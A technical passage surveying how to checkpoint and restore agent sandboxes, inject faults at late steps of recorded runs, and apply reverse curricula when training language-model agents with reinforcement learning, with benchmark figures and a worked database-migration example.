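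Saving files and processes is not enough to restore an interactive shell session, which also depends on a terminal device. DAPLab built Waypoint to save file changes, processes and the terminal session together. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an early version called checkpoint-lite took 1.8 seconds for 2 GB of memory and 4.6 seconds for 2 GB of changed files. DAPLab also released StateFork, a common interface to Waypoint, Docker, CRIU and several other systems, so that a trainer can run the same agent on each and compare them.

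DAPLab used StateFork to run the same tree search on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with different systems for saving and restoring the sandbox. It compared the search with 20 independent attempts per task, which solved fewer than 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. With Docker, the search did about as well as the independent attempts. With Podman (another container program) plus CRIU, it did worse, which DAPLab attributes to slow checkpoints and missing terminal state. With Waypoint, it matched the independent attempts in under ten minutes and eventually beat them. The results suggest that a partial restore can be worse than a clean start, but Waypoint's developers ran the test, it concerns search rather than training, and it does not separate the effect of faster checkpoints from that of more complete ones.

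If a desktop agent's applications run in the container but the display server runs on the host, a restored application may not match its window, clipboard or cursor. *TClone* (2026) avoids this by running the display server inside the container too.

### Copy-on-write files and forked processes

Most of the methods described so far spend much of their time copying data that has not changed. In the coding searches analysed in DeltaBox, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory. A copy-on-write system lets snapshots share the same data and copies a block only when a process writes to it.

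Linux's layered copy-on-write file system fixes its stack of layers at the start and cannot change it while the agent has files open. DeltaBox removes this limit. It saves the sandbox's state by freezing the current writable layer and putting an empty one on top. Restoring a state means switching back to an older stack, which takes 0.19 milliseconds no matter how old the state is.

DeltaBox saves the contents of memory by forking the agent's process between actions. This creates a second process that shares the same memory, which DeltaBox keeps frozen. To restore the saved state, it forks the frozen process. DeltaBox also makes a CRIU copy in the background, which it uses if it has discarded the frozen process or if the agent had other threads or child processes running. Restoring from that copy took 9.3 milliseconds on average.

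The researchers compared six methods by replaying recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per search. The mean times were:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine, incremental snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
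| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

For replay, the save time is how long it takes to copy the clean repository once. DeltaBox takes 10.8 milliseconds to save, but this doesn't delay the agent because the save happens while the model generates its next output.

However, the frozen processes take up memory. Without clean-up, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. One remedy is to skip the checkpoint after commands that only read files, which accounted for 77% of the checkpoints, and rerun those commands after a restore. DeltaBox rolls back only the files in the task's repository, so if the agent changes a system-wide configuration file, the change may remain in every later restart. A trainer would have to prevent such changes or bring those files under DeltaBox's control.

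### Small virtual machines

A virtual-machine snapshot saves a guest computer's entire memory, including the kernel, every process and the terminal. Agent sandboxes commonly use Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines. *Sandman* notes that the training system for the model Kimi K3 uses Firecracker, while Kimi K2's used Kubernetes, which manages containers. Firecracker's memory snapshot does not include the virtual disk, so the system has to take a disk snapshot at the same moment.

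CubeSandbox and E2B save both and restore in about half a second. More than half of that time is spent waiting for the agent's program inside the machine to respond. Ordinary cloud machines are far slower. Xu and colleagues took 353 seconds to save and restore one on Amazon's cloud, with no added data.

The difference between a half-second restore and a two-millisecond one matters most when a trainer starts many copies at once. DeltaBox can create up to 64 copies of a saved state in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Its researchers calculate from measured times that GPUs would be busy for 95 to 97% of a training step, compared with 66 to 67% for E2B and 47 to 57% for CubeSandbox. But the calculation uses very short rollouts. For 64 copies, the figures imply that creating the sandboxes and generating the rollouts together took 3.7 seconds with DeltaBox and 12.2 seconds with CubeSandbox. That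 8.5-second difference would be less than 5% of a 182-second rollout like those of He and colleagues.

*NitroBox*, a paper on a lightweight sandbox for reinforcement learning, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and 32 concurrent sandboxes took 40.6 hours with Docker and 28.4 hours with NitroBox, with the same task pass rate. NitroBox was 10.6 times as fast as Docker at creating a sandbox, 24.6 times at resetting it and 19.1 times at deleting it. The nitrobox software package, apparently the paper's code, lists reset times of 16 milliseconds for NitroBox and 605 for Docker on a fast desktop processor. These resets return a sandbox to its clean initial state, so the 12 hours saved are not evidence about mid-task restarts. For mid-task restarts, the package offers file snapshots, or CRIU for users with administrator rights.

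### Sixteen restarts from step 40

Suppose a trainer wants 16 continuations from the state after a 40-step prefix. Each recorded command takes 2 seconds to run, and starting a clean sandbox with the agent's program takes 6 seconds. The processes use 1 GB of memory, and the changed files are small. The snapshot times are E2B's, from the table above.

One replay takes 6 + 40 × 2 = 86 seconds, so 16 replays take 1,376 seconds, or about 23 minutes of sandbox time. One snapshot and 16 restores take 1.07 + 16 × 0.425 = 7.9 seconds.

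| Approach | Time for 16 restarts | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every time | 1,376 s | a small log |
| One snapshot, at step 40 | 7.9 s | 1 GB |
| A snapshot of the changes after every step | 49.7 s | 5.8 GB |
| Keep the log, replay once, then take a snapshot | 94 s | a small log, plus 1 GB |

The second row works only if the trainer knows during the original run that step 40 will be worth returning to. Usually the trainer learns this only afterwards, for instance when the run has failed, so it has to save either every step or only the log.

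Saving every step uses a lot of storage. If each step changes 12.2% of memory, and only the changes are saved after the first step, one run takes 1 + 39 × 0.122 = 5.8 GB, and eight runs on each of 1,000 tasks take 46 TB. Full copies at every step would take 320 TB. If the trainer restarts from only one run in twenty, saving only the 400 chosen states takes 0.4 TB (last row of the table).

The last row is therefore a good default where commands are repeatable. The rebuilt state may differ from the original, but the trainer can compare the replay's outputs with those of the original run, and all 16 continuations then begin from the same state. Where commands are slow or their results vary, saving during the original run is safer. Every approach also requires the model to process the 40-step conversation again, which the table leaves out.

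### What changes between saving and restoring

Restoring even a complete snapshot can cause problems because conditions outside it have changed. For a process restored a day later, the clock jumps forward by a day. Logins expire, caches become invalid, and a build tool that compares file dates may rebuild the wrong things. The nitrobox package uses a Linux feature called a time namespace to keep timers continuous across a restore, but time namespaces do not change the calendar date.

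A restored process may also hold one end of a network connection whose other end is gone. Xu and colleagues note that the remote server's connection counters, login tokens and web page no longer match the restored process. DeltaBox avoids this mismatch for the language model, but not for other services, by keeping the model's connections in a separate process outside the snapshot.

Replies can change too, for example when a package index lists a new version. A trainer can record replies and serve them again, but a policy that is learning will make calls that have no recorded reply. *ACRFence* (2026), a protection system for agents that restart from checkpoints, logs each call that can't be undone, and after a restore a language model compares new calls with the log. If a new call means the same as an old one, the agent gets the recorded reply. If it differs, for instance in who receives a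 payment, ACRFence blocks it until the caller explicitly opens a new branch. If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence notifies the agent before the call goes out. This protects the outside world, but in training it could add messages to the conversation that the policy would not see in an ordinary run. A simulated payment service inside the sandbox would avoid both the outside effects and the extra messages.

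Restoring a process also restores the state of its random-number generator, so 16 copies of a running program may all run their tests in the same random order. This makes the continuations easier to compare but gives the agent less varied practice, so whether to keep that state should be a deliberate choice. The seed for sampling the model's outputs should not be saved in the snapshot, because restoring it could make all 16 continuations identical.

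Data in a remote database is harder to restore than data inside the sandbox. After a restore, DeltaBox repeats requests that are safe to repeat, such as package downloads, but undoing a database write requires support from the remote service. *Planarian* describes snapshots that include the affected state of remote services, even those with no checkpoint function of their own. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026) argues that no database can yet support thousands of low-overhead branches without slowing ordinary queries. For training, the simplest solution is usually to run the database inside the sandbox, save it with everything else, and block writes to anything outside.

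### Testing a restore

The basic test is to restore the same snapshot twice, run the same actions in both copies and compare the results. boxd's *Reproducible RL environments*, documentation from a sandbox vendor, recommends this test with the same random seed in both copies. It attributes any remaining difference to unseeded randomness, clock readings or network calls.

But two copies can agree and both be wrong. If the snapshot leaves out the test server, the server is missing from both. The trainer therefore also needs to know what happened when the original sandbox carried on without a restore. This often costs nothing, because the recorded run already contains the next few actions and their outputs. The comparison has three possible results:

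- If the two copies differ from each other, something varies between restores, such as the clock, a network reply or a random seed.
- If they match each other but not the original run, the snapshot is probably leaving something out, or something outside has changed since the original run.
- If all three match, the restore is sound as far as those actions could reveal.

The actions therefore have to check whatever might be missing. They could print the working directory and environment variables, list background jobs, query the test server and run the tests. The comparison should cover outputs, exit codes, file checksums and running processes. Timestamps and request numbers will differ harmlessly, so the trainer should mask them before comparing. The test is worth repeating on another machine and a day later, because a test run a minute after saving won't catch a login that hasn't expired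 yet.

Belayer ran a stricter version of this test on three synthetic sequences of six actions, which changed files, memory, random-number state and the position in an open file. It stopped containers at random moments, recovered them, ran the remaining actions and compared the final state with that of an uninterrupted run. All 593 interrupted runs ended in the correct state, 530 of them from a checkpoint and 63 from the beginning because no checkpoint was ready. With no failures in 530 restores, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to these three sequences. The sequences stayed inside the container, so a trainer whose tasks involve a database or a live server still has to test whether those recover correctly.

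Restoring a sandbox twice at E2B's restore speed and running five 2-second commands after each restore takes about 21 seconds. This is short compared with running 16 rollouts of several minutes each from a state that might be broken.

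## Building a late-fault exercise from a restored state

A sound restore returns the agent to a late step where nothing has gone wrong yet, so the trainer still has to introduce a fault. How they do so determines what the agent practises. Handling a fault takes at least three skills: noticing it, diagnosing its cause and repairing the damage. An agent can be better at one and worse at another. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups showed no clear difference in recovery.

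### Three ways to supply the fault

The trainer can restore a sound state and inject a fault from outside, for instance through a layer between the agent and its tools. The trainer controls the fault and knows that a repair exists. The agent has to diagnose and repair the fault, and must also notice it if there is no explicit error message. Either way, the agent gets no practice in doubting its own earlier work, because that work was fine.

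An injected fault may also never fire. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* attached two of its faults to particular tools that the reference solution used, but agents didn't always call those tools, so the faults fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. A trainer should log whether the fault fired, so that runs without a fault aren't counted as recoveries.

Restoring the state just after the policy's own mistake leaves the wrong step in the conversation and the sandbox. The agent has to find and repair it, but gets no practice avoiding it.

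*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning text. It stores the model's own unsafe lines of reasoning and starts reinforcement-learning rollouts from them to teach the model to return to a safe answer. It doesn't store new errors from these rollouts, because errors could then compound. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) trains on the model's own failed tool calls. A second model compares each failed call with the correct one and writes the error message that the call would have triggered. Because the agent always gets an explicit error message, it doesn't practice noticing errors on its own. Neither method restores a sandbox.

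**Inserting somebody else's mistake.** Another model, or an editor, can supply a mistake that the policy hasn't made. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) built test cases for desktop agents this way in *Lost in Recovery*. They replayed successful action sequences several times and kept those that succeeded every time. They replayed each of these up to a chosen step and had a separate policy take wrong actions from there. The original actions are known to work from that step, so the test can replay the rest of them after the agent's repair and check whether the task still succeeds. Agents seldom returned to the earlier state on their own. A dedicated recovery policy, given a picture and description of the target state, succeeded more than ten times as often, which suggests the agents lacked the habit of going back more than the ability to do so.

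*PALADIN* (2025) instead edits the text of recorded trajectories. It adds tool failures, cuts each trajectory at the failure and has GPT-5 write the recovery. This takes few resources, but no sandbox runs the repair, so the written recovery might not have worked.

Inserted mistakes may also be a poor substitute for real ones. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models trained partly on errors that other researchers had inserted into correct phone-agent runs. The models ranked about 90% of action pairs correctly on that data, but only 44% to 49%, about chance, on 72 pairs that followed agents' real first errors. They also reached only 61% on 28 pairs without a preceding error, so part of the drop comes from harder comparisons. The result may also not carry over to policies, which take actions rather than score them. Still, a trainer who can collect the policy's own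 mistakes has some reason to prefer them.

| Exercise | Noticing | Diagnosing and repairing | What it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Only if the fault is quiet | Yes | Doubting its own work |
| Policy's own mistake | Only if the restart comes before the symptom | Yes | Avoiding the mistake |
| Another model's or editor's mistake | Only if the restart comes before the symptom | Yes, on unfamiliar work | The errors it usually makes |

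### How far before the fault to restart

If the agent starts after an error message, it no longer has to notice the fault. Starting several steps earlier restores that part of the exercise, but every rollout then takes more steps, and some rollouts fail before they reach the fault.

With an injected fault, the trainer can choose the distance, because the fault will fire whenever its condition is met. If the mistake is already in the prefix, the restart has to come after it, because otherwise the policy may avoid the mistake. The useful distance is then the gap between the mistake and its first visible symptom. For example, if the agent edits the wrong file at step 30 and a test fails at step 36, restarting at step 31 lets it practise all three skills, while restarting after the failed test leaves only two.

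Lim and colleagues restored 312 failed runs to the states just before and just after the first error, then measured how often the agent finished the task from each. When the error came within the first three steps, starting before it raised success by 8.8 percentage points compared with starting after it. When the agent had taken at least seven steps before the error, the gain was only 3.4 points. They also compared a good first repair step with a bad one, letting the agent choose its own actions afterward. The good step made no useful difference after early errors (−1.0 points) but added 5.9 points after late ones. This shift in benefit, from restarting before the error to taking a good first repair step, appeared in 17 of 18 models and among runs of similar length.

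This suggests that retrying the failed step is a weaker substitute for repair when the error comes late, though seven steps is not very late. It also suggests that the trainer can make a hard exercise easier by starting the agent after a good first repair step.

To restart just after a mistake, the trainer has to know where the mistake is, and model judges tend to place it too late. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chance of success from different points in failed runs. The best restart points came after 7 steps on average, while the judge OpenAI o3 chose points after 44. Restarting at the best points would have raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the points the judges chose would have lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges also interrupted runs that were going to succeed. A late label may also give a state in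 which the symptoms are already visible, which matters if the trainer wants the policy to repair its own mistake. If the trainer wants the policy to avoid the mistake, a late label is a problem because the prefix already contains it.

### A migration in which one write silently fails

Suppose an agent has to move 120,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. Each new row gets a fresh id and keeps the old customer number in a separate column. In a run without faults, the agent spends steps 1 to 23 reading the code and preparing a copy script. In steps 24 to 35 it copies the records in twelve batches of 10,000, one per step, so it copies batch 11 in step 34. It then builds the indexes (step 36), switches the application to the new table (37), runs the application's tests (38), deletes the old table (39) and writes a report (40).

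The trainer takes a snapshot after step 31, when eight batches are in the new table. It contains the exact conversation, the files and the running database, all from the same prefix, as *Belayer* requires. The trainer also keeps a copy of the old table outside the sandbox for the success test.

A layer between the agent and the database injects the fault. After the first completed write that includes customers 100,001 to 110,000, the layer deletes those rows from the new table and passes on the database's normal reply, which reports success. It does this only once, so if the agent copies the batch again, the rows stay in place. The trigger is the set of rows rather than the step number because the policy may copy the last four batches with a single command.

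The application's tests look up customers from the first batch only, so they pass. The agent will find the loss only if it compares the tables before deleting the old one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, by contrast, the quiet fault altered a returned value but left the underlying data correct, so an agent could sometimes miss the fault and still finish with the right result.

The table shows what the agent would have left to practise from each possible restart step. The last column again assumes a 0.97 chance of success at each ordinary step and no recovery from earlier errors.

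| Start | Practice with the fault | Steps left on the normal route | Rollouts that reach the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | All three skills | 40 | 37% |
| After step 23 | All three, plus planning checks for the whole copy | 17 | 74% |
| After step 31 | All three | 9 | 94% |
| After step 34 | All three, but the failed write is already done | 6 | 100% |
| After step 36, with a count showing 110,000 rows | Diagnosing and repairing | 4 | 100% |
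| After step 36, with a list of the missing customers | Repairing | 4 | 100% |

This fault gives no error message, so the agent still has to notice it even when restarted after step 34. By then, however, the agent can no longer build a check into the write, such as counting the rows before and after. Restarting after step 31 gives it that chance and adds only three steps to each rollout, so it is probably the best default here. If the policy never finds the loss, the trainer can begin with the restart points in the last two rows and move to earlier ones later.

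The success test sets the return to 1 if every old customer number appears exactly once in the new table, the contents match the trainer's copy, the old table is gone and the application works, and to 0 otherwise. The agent gets no reward just for reporting a problem, because rewarding reports would also reward false alarms.

An agent can pass this test by emptying the new table and copying everything again, which is a valid repair but involves little diagnosis. The trainer can check the database's query log to see whether the agent recopied everything and whether it compared the tables. The log is more reliable than a model's judgement of the agent's comments. When *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* used a model to judge whether agents had treated a result as a problem, the model agreed with a human in 86% of cases, and a finer three-way judgement was too unreliable to use.

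**The clean twin.** The trainer also runs the task from the same snapshot with the same layer in place but no deletion. The success test stays the same. An agent that copies batch 11 a second time in the twin creates 10,000 duplicates and fails. Here are the returns for three simple behaviours when half of the rollouts contain the fault:

| Behaviour | With the fault | Clean twin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
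| Never checks | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always copies batch 11 twice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compares the tables and copies only missing rows | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the twin, copying batch 11 twice earns as much reward as checking and is easier to learn. The trainer should also vary which batch fails. The equal shares keep the arithmetic simple, but real training would probably need far fewer faults. For example, *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) limited correction examples to about 2.5% of its training data after a larger share had made the model press "back" repeatedly.

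The trainer should judge each run by the success test instead of comparing the final states of the two versions, because agents often reach different final states even without faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

### Going back to the first harmful step

*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), or SRC, corrects web agents at the point where they first go wrong. The student model takes up to three actions, and a teacher model then either accepts them or identifies the first harmful one. The teacher is instructed to accept unusual routes as long as they still lead toward the goal.

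If the teacher rejects an action, SRC resets the website and replays everything before that action. The teacher then looks at the restored page and supplies one correction, and the student continues from there. A program checks whether the finished run completed the task. SRC keeps a varied selection of successful runs and trains the student to imitate their actions and the teacher's corrections. On WebArena-Infinity, a set of simulated websites, this produced 977 successful runs and 9,183 training examples.

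The success rates below are for agents working without the teacher. The researchers used part of OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

| Training | WebArena-Infinity | WebArena-Lite | OSWorld subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 15.8% | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Expert runs | 25.3% | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| Switching to an expert at a random point | 20.4% | 17.0% | – |
| Correcting after the run has ended | 31.8% | 26.8% | – |
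| Expert runs plus SRC | 35.0% | 24.0% | 40.2% |

The comparison with random switching suggests that where the correction happens matters. SRC did better than correction after the run on one benchmark and worse on the other. Its gain over expert runs alone could come partly from having more training data.

The researchers also varied how many actions the student takes before each review. Reviewing after every three actions gave the highest success rate during data collection, 51.9%, with 2,529 requests to the teacher. Reviewing every action took 3,324 requests and did no better. Reviewing after every seven lowered the success rate to 50.6%.

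Like *CUA-Master*, SRC rolls back the mistake, so the student gets no practice repairing it. Only 14.2% of the examples, about 1,300, came from the teacher's corrections. However, SRC can keep a rejected branch as a separate run and let the student finish it. If that run succeeds, it may include a real repair.

In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) remove even successful repairs from the training data. When a model writes code that crashes and then fixes it, they replace the failed attempt with the fixed code, as if the model had been right the first time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, against 66.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and also did better on coding. For another model, they left 30% of the runs unedited to preserve its ability to debug. So practice at repair can come at the expense of practice at getting things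 right, at least for small models and errors that a Python interpreter reports. They didn't test agents on quiet faults.

### Why a rewind can spoil the exercise

An agent that can rewind while it works may not need to repair anything. *AgentRewind* restores both the conversation and the workspace files to a checkpoint the agent chooses, and adds a note about the abandoned attempt. The paper compares continuing each of 50 stuck runs from the same state with and without rewinding. Agents completed 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without it.

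In one task, an agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately broken ones. In the run without rewinding, the agent repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It later made replacements, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake and then returned to the checkpoint just before it. The library repair was still in place, the six files were unchanged, and the agent had the note warning against the wrong setting. It then chose the right setting and completed the task.

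That is a good result for a user, but the agent never restored a damaged file. If a trainer offered the same action during reinforcement learning, a successful rewind and a successful repair would earn the same return. If rewinding succeeded about 30% of the time and repair about 8%, training would probably favour rewinding.

The same would happen in the migration. An agent that found the missing rows could rewind to step 33 and copy batch 11 again. The write would now succeed, because the fault fires only once, and the agent would never have to work out which rows were missing. (If the snapshot also restored the layer's record that it fired, the fault would return and the agent might loop.) An exercise meant to train repair should therefore leave out the rewind action. It should also avoid doom states, such as one where the sandbox has no other copy of the six files.

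### Fault injection in current training methods

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the migration exercise. The researchers collected 177,700 tool results from agent benchmarks, sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families, and injected similar errors at random into 557 simulated services. For failed runs, they saved the state just before the first wrong turn. They restored that state, gave the model a written hint about the mistake, and kept the continuations that succeeded. They then trained the model to imitate those continuations without seeing the hint.

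This method both injects faults and restores snapshots, but for different purposes. Restoring a snapshot returns the agent to a point before its own mistake, so the agent mostly practises avoiding that mistake, as in SRC. The reinforcement-learning stage starts every task from the beginning and injects faults into only some of the rollouts. Because the faults came from error results, faults that produce no error, like the lost write, are probably rare or absent.

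The trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% on one set of tasks with unreliable tools and users, and 12.3% on a harder set. Removing the self-correction examples built from restored snapshots lowered the scores to 41.3% and 8.9%. This was the largest drop from removing any single component, though it also reduced the amount of training data. On the harder set, the full method scored below the 14.2% reached by NoisyAgent, an earlier method that trains with faults and a plain reward.

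Lim and colleagues trained a small model on states recorded just after agents made their first error. Its success rate from such states rose from 21.5% to 30.8%, but it did slightly worse on ordinary runs. The percentages are consistent with a test of 65 tasks, so the gain would be about six tasks and the loss one. During training, however, a reward model scored the proposed actions and they were never executed, so training never tested whether a repair worked.

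No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to restore a late sandbox state, inject a fault there and run reinforcement learning on the live continuations. Researchers have tested fault injection, restarts and training from mistakes separately, but have not yet measured the gain from combining all three.

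## Moving the starting point backward as the agent improves

The migration exercise can begin after step 36, with a list of the missing customers already in the conversation, or as early as step 1. An agent that always starts late learns to repair the loss but not to look for it. An agent that starts at step 1 reaches the fault in about 37% of its rollouts, and if it rarely notices the loss, whole groups of rollouts will fail. A reverse curriculum starts the agent late and moves the starting point back as its success rate rises. Published versions differ in where the starting points come from, when they move, and how much training still uses old ones.

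### Growing outward from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks that give a reward only on completion, such as turning a key in a lock. Their algorithm needs one example of the finished state and a simulator that the trainer can reset to any state, but no demonstration. The algorithm keeps a list of good starts, which at first contains only the finished state, and repeats four steps.

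1. **Explore from the good starts.** The program resets the simulator to a random good start, takes 50 random actions and stores the states along the way. It repeats this until it has 10,000 states, then keeps 200 of them at random.
2. **Add old starts.** It adds 100 good starts from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget how to finish from them.
3. **Train.** The policy practises from these 300 states with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
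4. **Select.** Using the results of those training episodes, the program keeps the states from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. These become the good starts for the next round.

The program takes random actions rather than changing the robot's position directly, because any state the robot reaches by acting is physically possible. Even a small random change made directly to the joint angles can put the hand inside another object.

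The success-rate limits of 0.1 and 0.9 exclude starting states from which the policy would learn little. The same reasoning applies to GRPO, although this work predates it. By the formula given earlier, a group of eight rollouts gives no signal less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 0.5, 43% of the time at 0.1 or 0.9, and 85% at 0.02. The success estimates are rough. A training batch has 50,000 simulator steps and most tasks allow 500 steps per episode, so if every episode fails, a batch contains only about 100 episodes to cover 300 starts. Florensa and colleagues found the estimates good enough in practice.

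When training starts were spread uniformly over the whole area around the goal, the policy succeeded in about 10% of test episodes at fitting a tight ring onto a peg and about 2% at inserting and turning a key. Almost all of those successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. With the reverse curriculum, the policy also succeeded from many distant starts.

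The uniform batches also contained easy starts (in the ring task's test set, 14% of the states had the ring on the peg already), so having some easy starts was not enough for the policy to learn the harder ones. Exploring only from the previous round's good starts also helped. When the program explored from all of that round's starts, the policy learned more slowly, though it still did better than with uniform starts.

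### Why software tasks are hard to reverse

The algorithm assumes that random actions can lead from the finished state to every relevant starting state, and back again. This assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, which can pull a ring off a peg about as easily as push it on, but usually false for software.

Once the migration is finished, the old table is gone, and random commands won't bring it back. Random edits to a repaired program will mostly produce syntax errors and are very unlikely to produce a sensible half-finished repair.

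The agent's conversation is also irreversible, because it only grows. Acting from the finished state adds another step, so the agent has now completed the task and then damaged the result, which is very different from being one step short of completion.

To move the starting point backward through an existing task, the trainer must restore earlier points in a recorded run, either from snapshots or by replay. Deliberately breaking a working program creates a new repair task, but that task begins with an empty conversation, so it gives no practice with late steps. Two other parts of the algorithm, choosing starts of intermediate difficulty and continuing to practise from old ones, work for software without change.

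### Following one demonstration backward

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* uses a recorded run in this way. The algorithm starts with its reset point τ at the end of the demonstration.

1. Each of 1,024 parallel workers picks a start at random from a short stretch of the demonstration that ends at τ.
2. The worker replays the few demonstrated actions just before that start, to fill the network's memory. The update ignores these actions.
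3. The policy plays on from there. The episode counts as a success if it scores at least as much as the demonstrator did over the same part of the game.
4. If at least 20% of the episodes succeed, τ moves back by a fixed number of steps.

Training ends when τ reaches the beginning of the game. A threshold of 20% is enough because the policy does not have to master each stretch before the starting point moves back. Every later episode that gets far enough plays the same stretch again.

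The paper explains the advantage with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. An agent has to walk along a cliff of N states. In each state, one of two actions takes it forward and the other makes it fall, and it gets a reward only at the far end. The agent has to learn the right action separately for each state.

In a task with N actions to learn, an untrained agent that starts at the beginning needs a number of steps that grows as 2^N to get its first reward. With the reverse curriculum, the agent starts one step from the end, learns that action, then starts one step earlier, and so on. Practising each action takes at most about N steps, so the total grows as N².

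| Length N | 2^N | N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,600 |

These are growth rates, and the actual step counts differ by a constant factor. If one success is enough to learn an action permanently, an agent that always starts from the beginning needs about 2.1 million steps on average at N = 20, because it makes about a million attempts of two steps each. With the reverse curriculum, it needs about 230 steps. In the paper's experiment, an ordinary learning algorithm showed the same two patterns of growth.

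The expected number of runs per success grows exponentially with task length, and it grows quickly here because the untrained agent gets each step wrong half of the time. A language-model agent with a 0.97 chance of success at each of 50 steps completes one run in 4.6, which is often enough to train on. If it handles five of those steps correctly only 10% of the time, however, it completes about one run in 390,000. When it starts just before the last of those five steps, it succeeds in nearly one run in ten. A reverse curriculum therefore matters most for tasks with several steps that the policy usually gets wrong.

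Novices recorded a demonstration of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 in about 15 minutes of play. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which the novices had not known it would do.

Training used 128 GPUs for two weeks (about 43,000 GPU-hours) and 50 billion frames of play. The researchers could not repeat a run that large, so nobody knows how reliably the method reaches this score.

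The policy also depended heavily on the game responding as expected. With "sticky" actions, the same random repeats as in Go-Explore's tests, the average score fell to 10,000. Replacing 1% of the actions with random ones lowered it to 8,400. This weakness doesn't seem inherent in backward training, because Go-Explore's policies later scored more than four times as high with sticky actions after backward training on several demonstrations. But a trainer who reports only success under the training conditions could easily overlook it.

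The method worked less well on Gravitar and Pitfall. A policy that starts earlier in a demonstration almost never reaches exactly the same later states, so it has to apply what it learned to similar states. The trained policies did this well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in the other two games, possibly because their images are harder to interpret. The researchers also found no training settings that got a policy through the full curriculum in either game.

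A coding agent has the same problem. If it starts at step 31, its conversation by step 34 will not match the recorded one word for word, so it may fail from there even if it succeeds from the step-34 snapshot.

### Fixed schedules and mixed starts

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, developed a similar method at about the same time, in which the trainer sets the schedule in advance. Each episode starts at a random point in a window of the demonstration, and the window moves back after a chosen number of training epochs, regardless of the agent's success rate. They report that the method needed far fewer samples than ordinary training in mazes and in Pommerman, a four-player game, and that the agent could outperform its demonstrator. However, Salimans and Chen, who wrote the earlier paper, found that a preset schedule wasn't good enough on Montezuma's Revenge, and that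 it was crucial to adjust the starting point to the agent's progress.

Resnick and colleagues also analysed how far the start should move each time. In their model, the agent walks through a graph whose greatest distance to the goal is M, and each move brings it closer with probability α. If the starting point moves back by m steps at a time, the training cost is at most proportional to

M² · α^(−m) · (1 − α^(m+1)) / (m · (1 − α)).

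For M = 50 and α = 0.5, the bound is about four times as large with five-step moves as with one-step moves, and 68 times as large with ten-step moves. For α = 0.9, one-step and ten-step moves give nearly the same bound. The analysis makes strong simplifying assumptions, but it suggests using long moves through parts of the task that the policy handles well and short moves through the parts it doesn't.

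Resnick and colleagues describe two situations in which their method would help little or do harm. A poor demonstration can slow learning because the agent spends its early training on a bad route that an ordinary learner might never have taken. If each attempt begins in a different state, a single demonstration covers very little of the task.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to written reasoning in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. Their prefix is the first part of a correct worked solution, and the model writes the rest, so there is no sandbox to restore. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight tasks, including mathematics and reading comprehension.

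| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | 60.19 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.48 |
| Starting points moved back in stages | 62.81 |
| All starting points mixed throughout (R3) | 65.62 |

Moving the starting point back in stages helped only a little, and performance fell sharply whenever a new stage began. Xi and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the easy starts. The final method, R3, trains on all the starting points at once instead of in order. Five or six starting points per solution were enough. Leaving out the hardest starts lowered the score, while leaving out the easiest made little difference. Giving larger rewards for harder starts also lowered the score, from 50.5 to between 41.9 and 44.1 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

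So a strict backward order was vital in Montezuma's Revenge but worse than no order in these reasoning tasks. The reason may be how often the policy succeeds from uniform starts. If it gets each step right with probability p and starts are uniform over N steps, its average success rate is (p + p² + … + p^N) / N. In the cliff walk with N = 20 and p = 0.5, that is 5%, so most rollouts are wasted. For an agent with 50 steps and p = 0.97, it is 51%, so uniform starts give plenty of successes and failures without a schedule. The tasks that Xi and colleagues used are closer to the second case, since they have few steps and the model could already do many of them.

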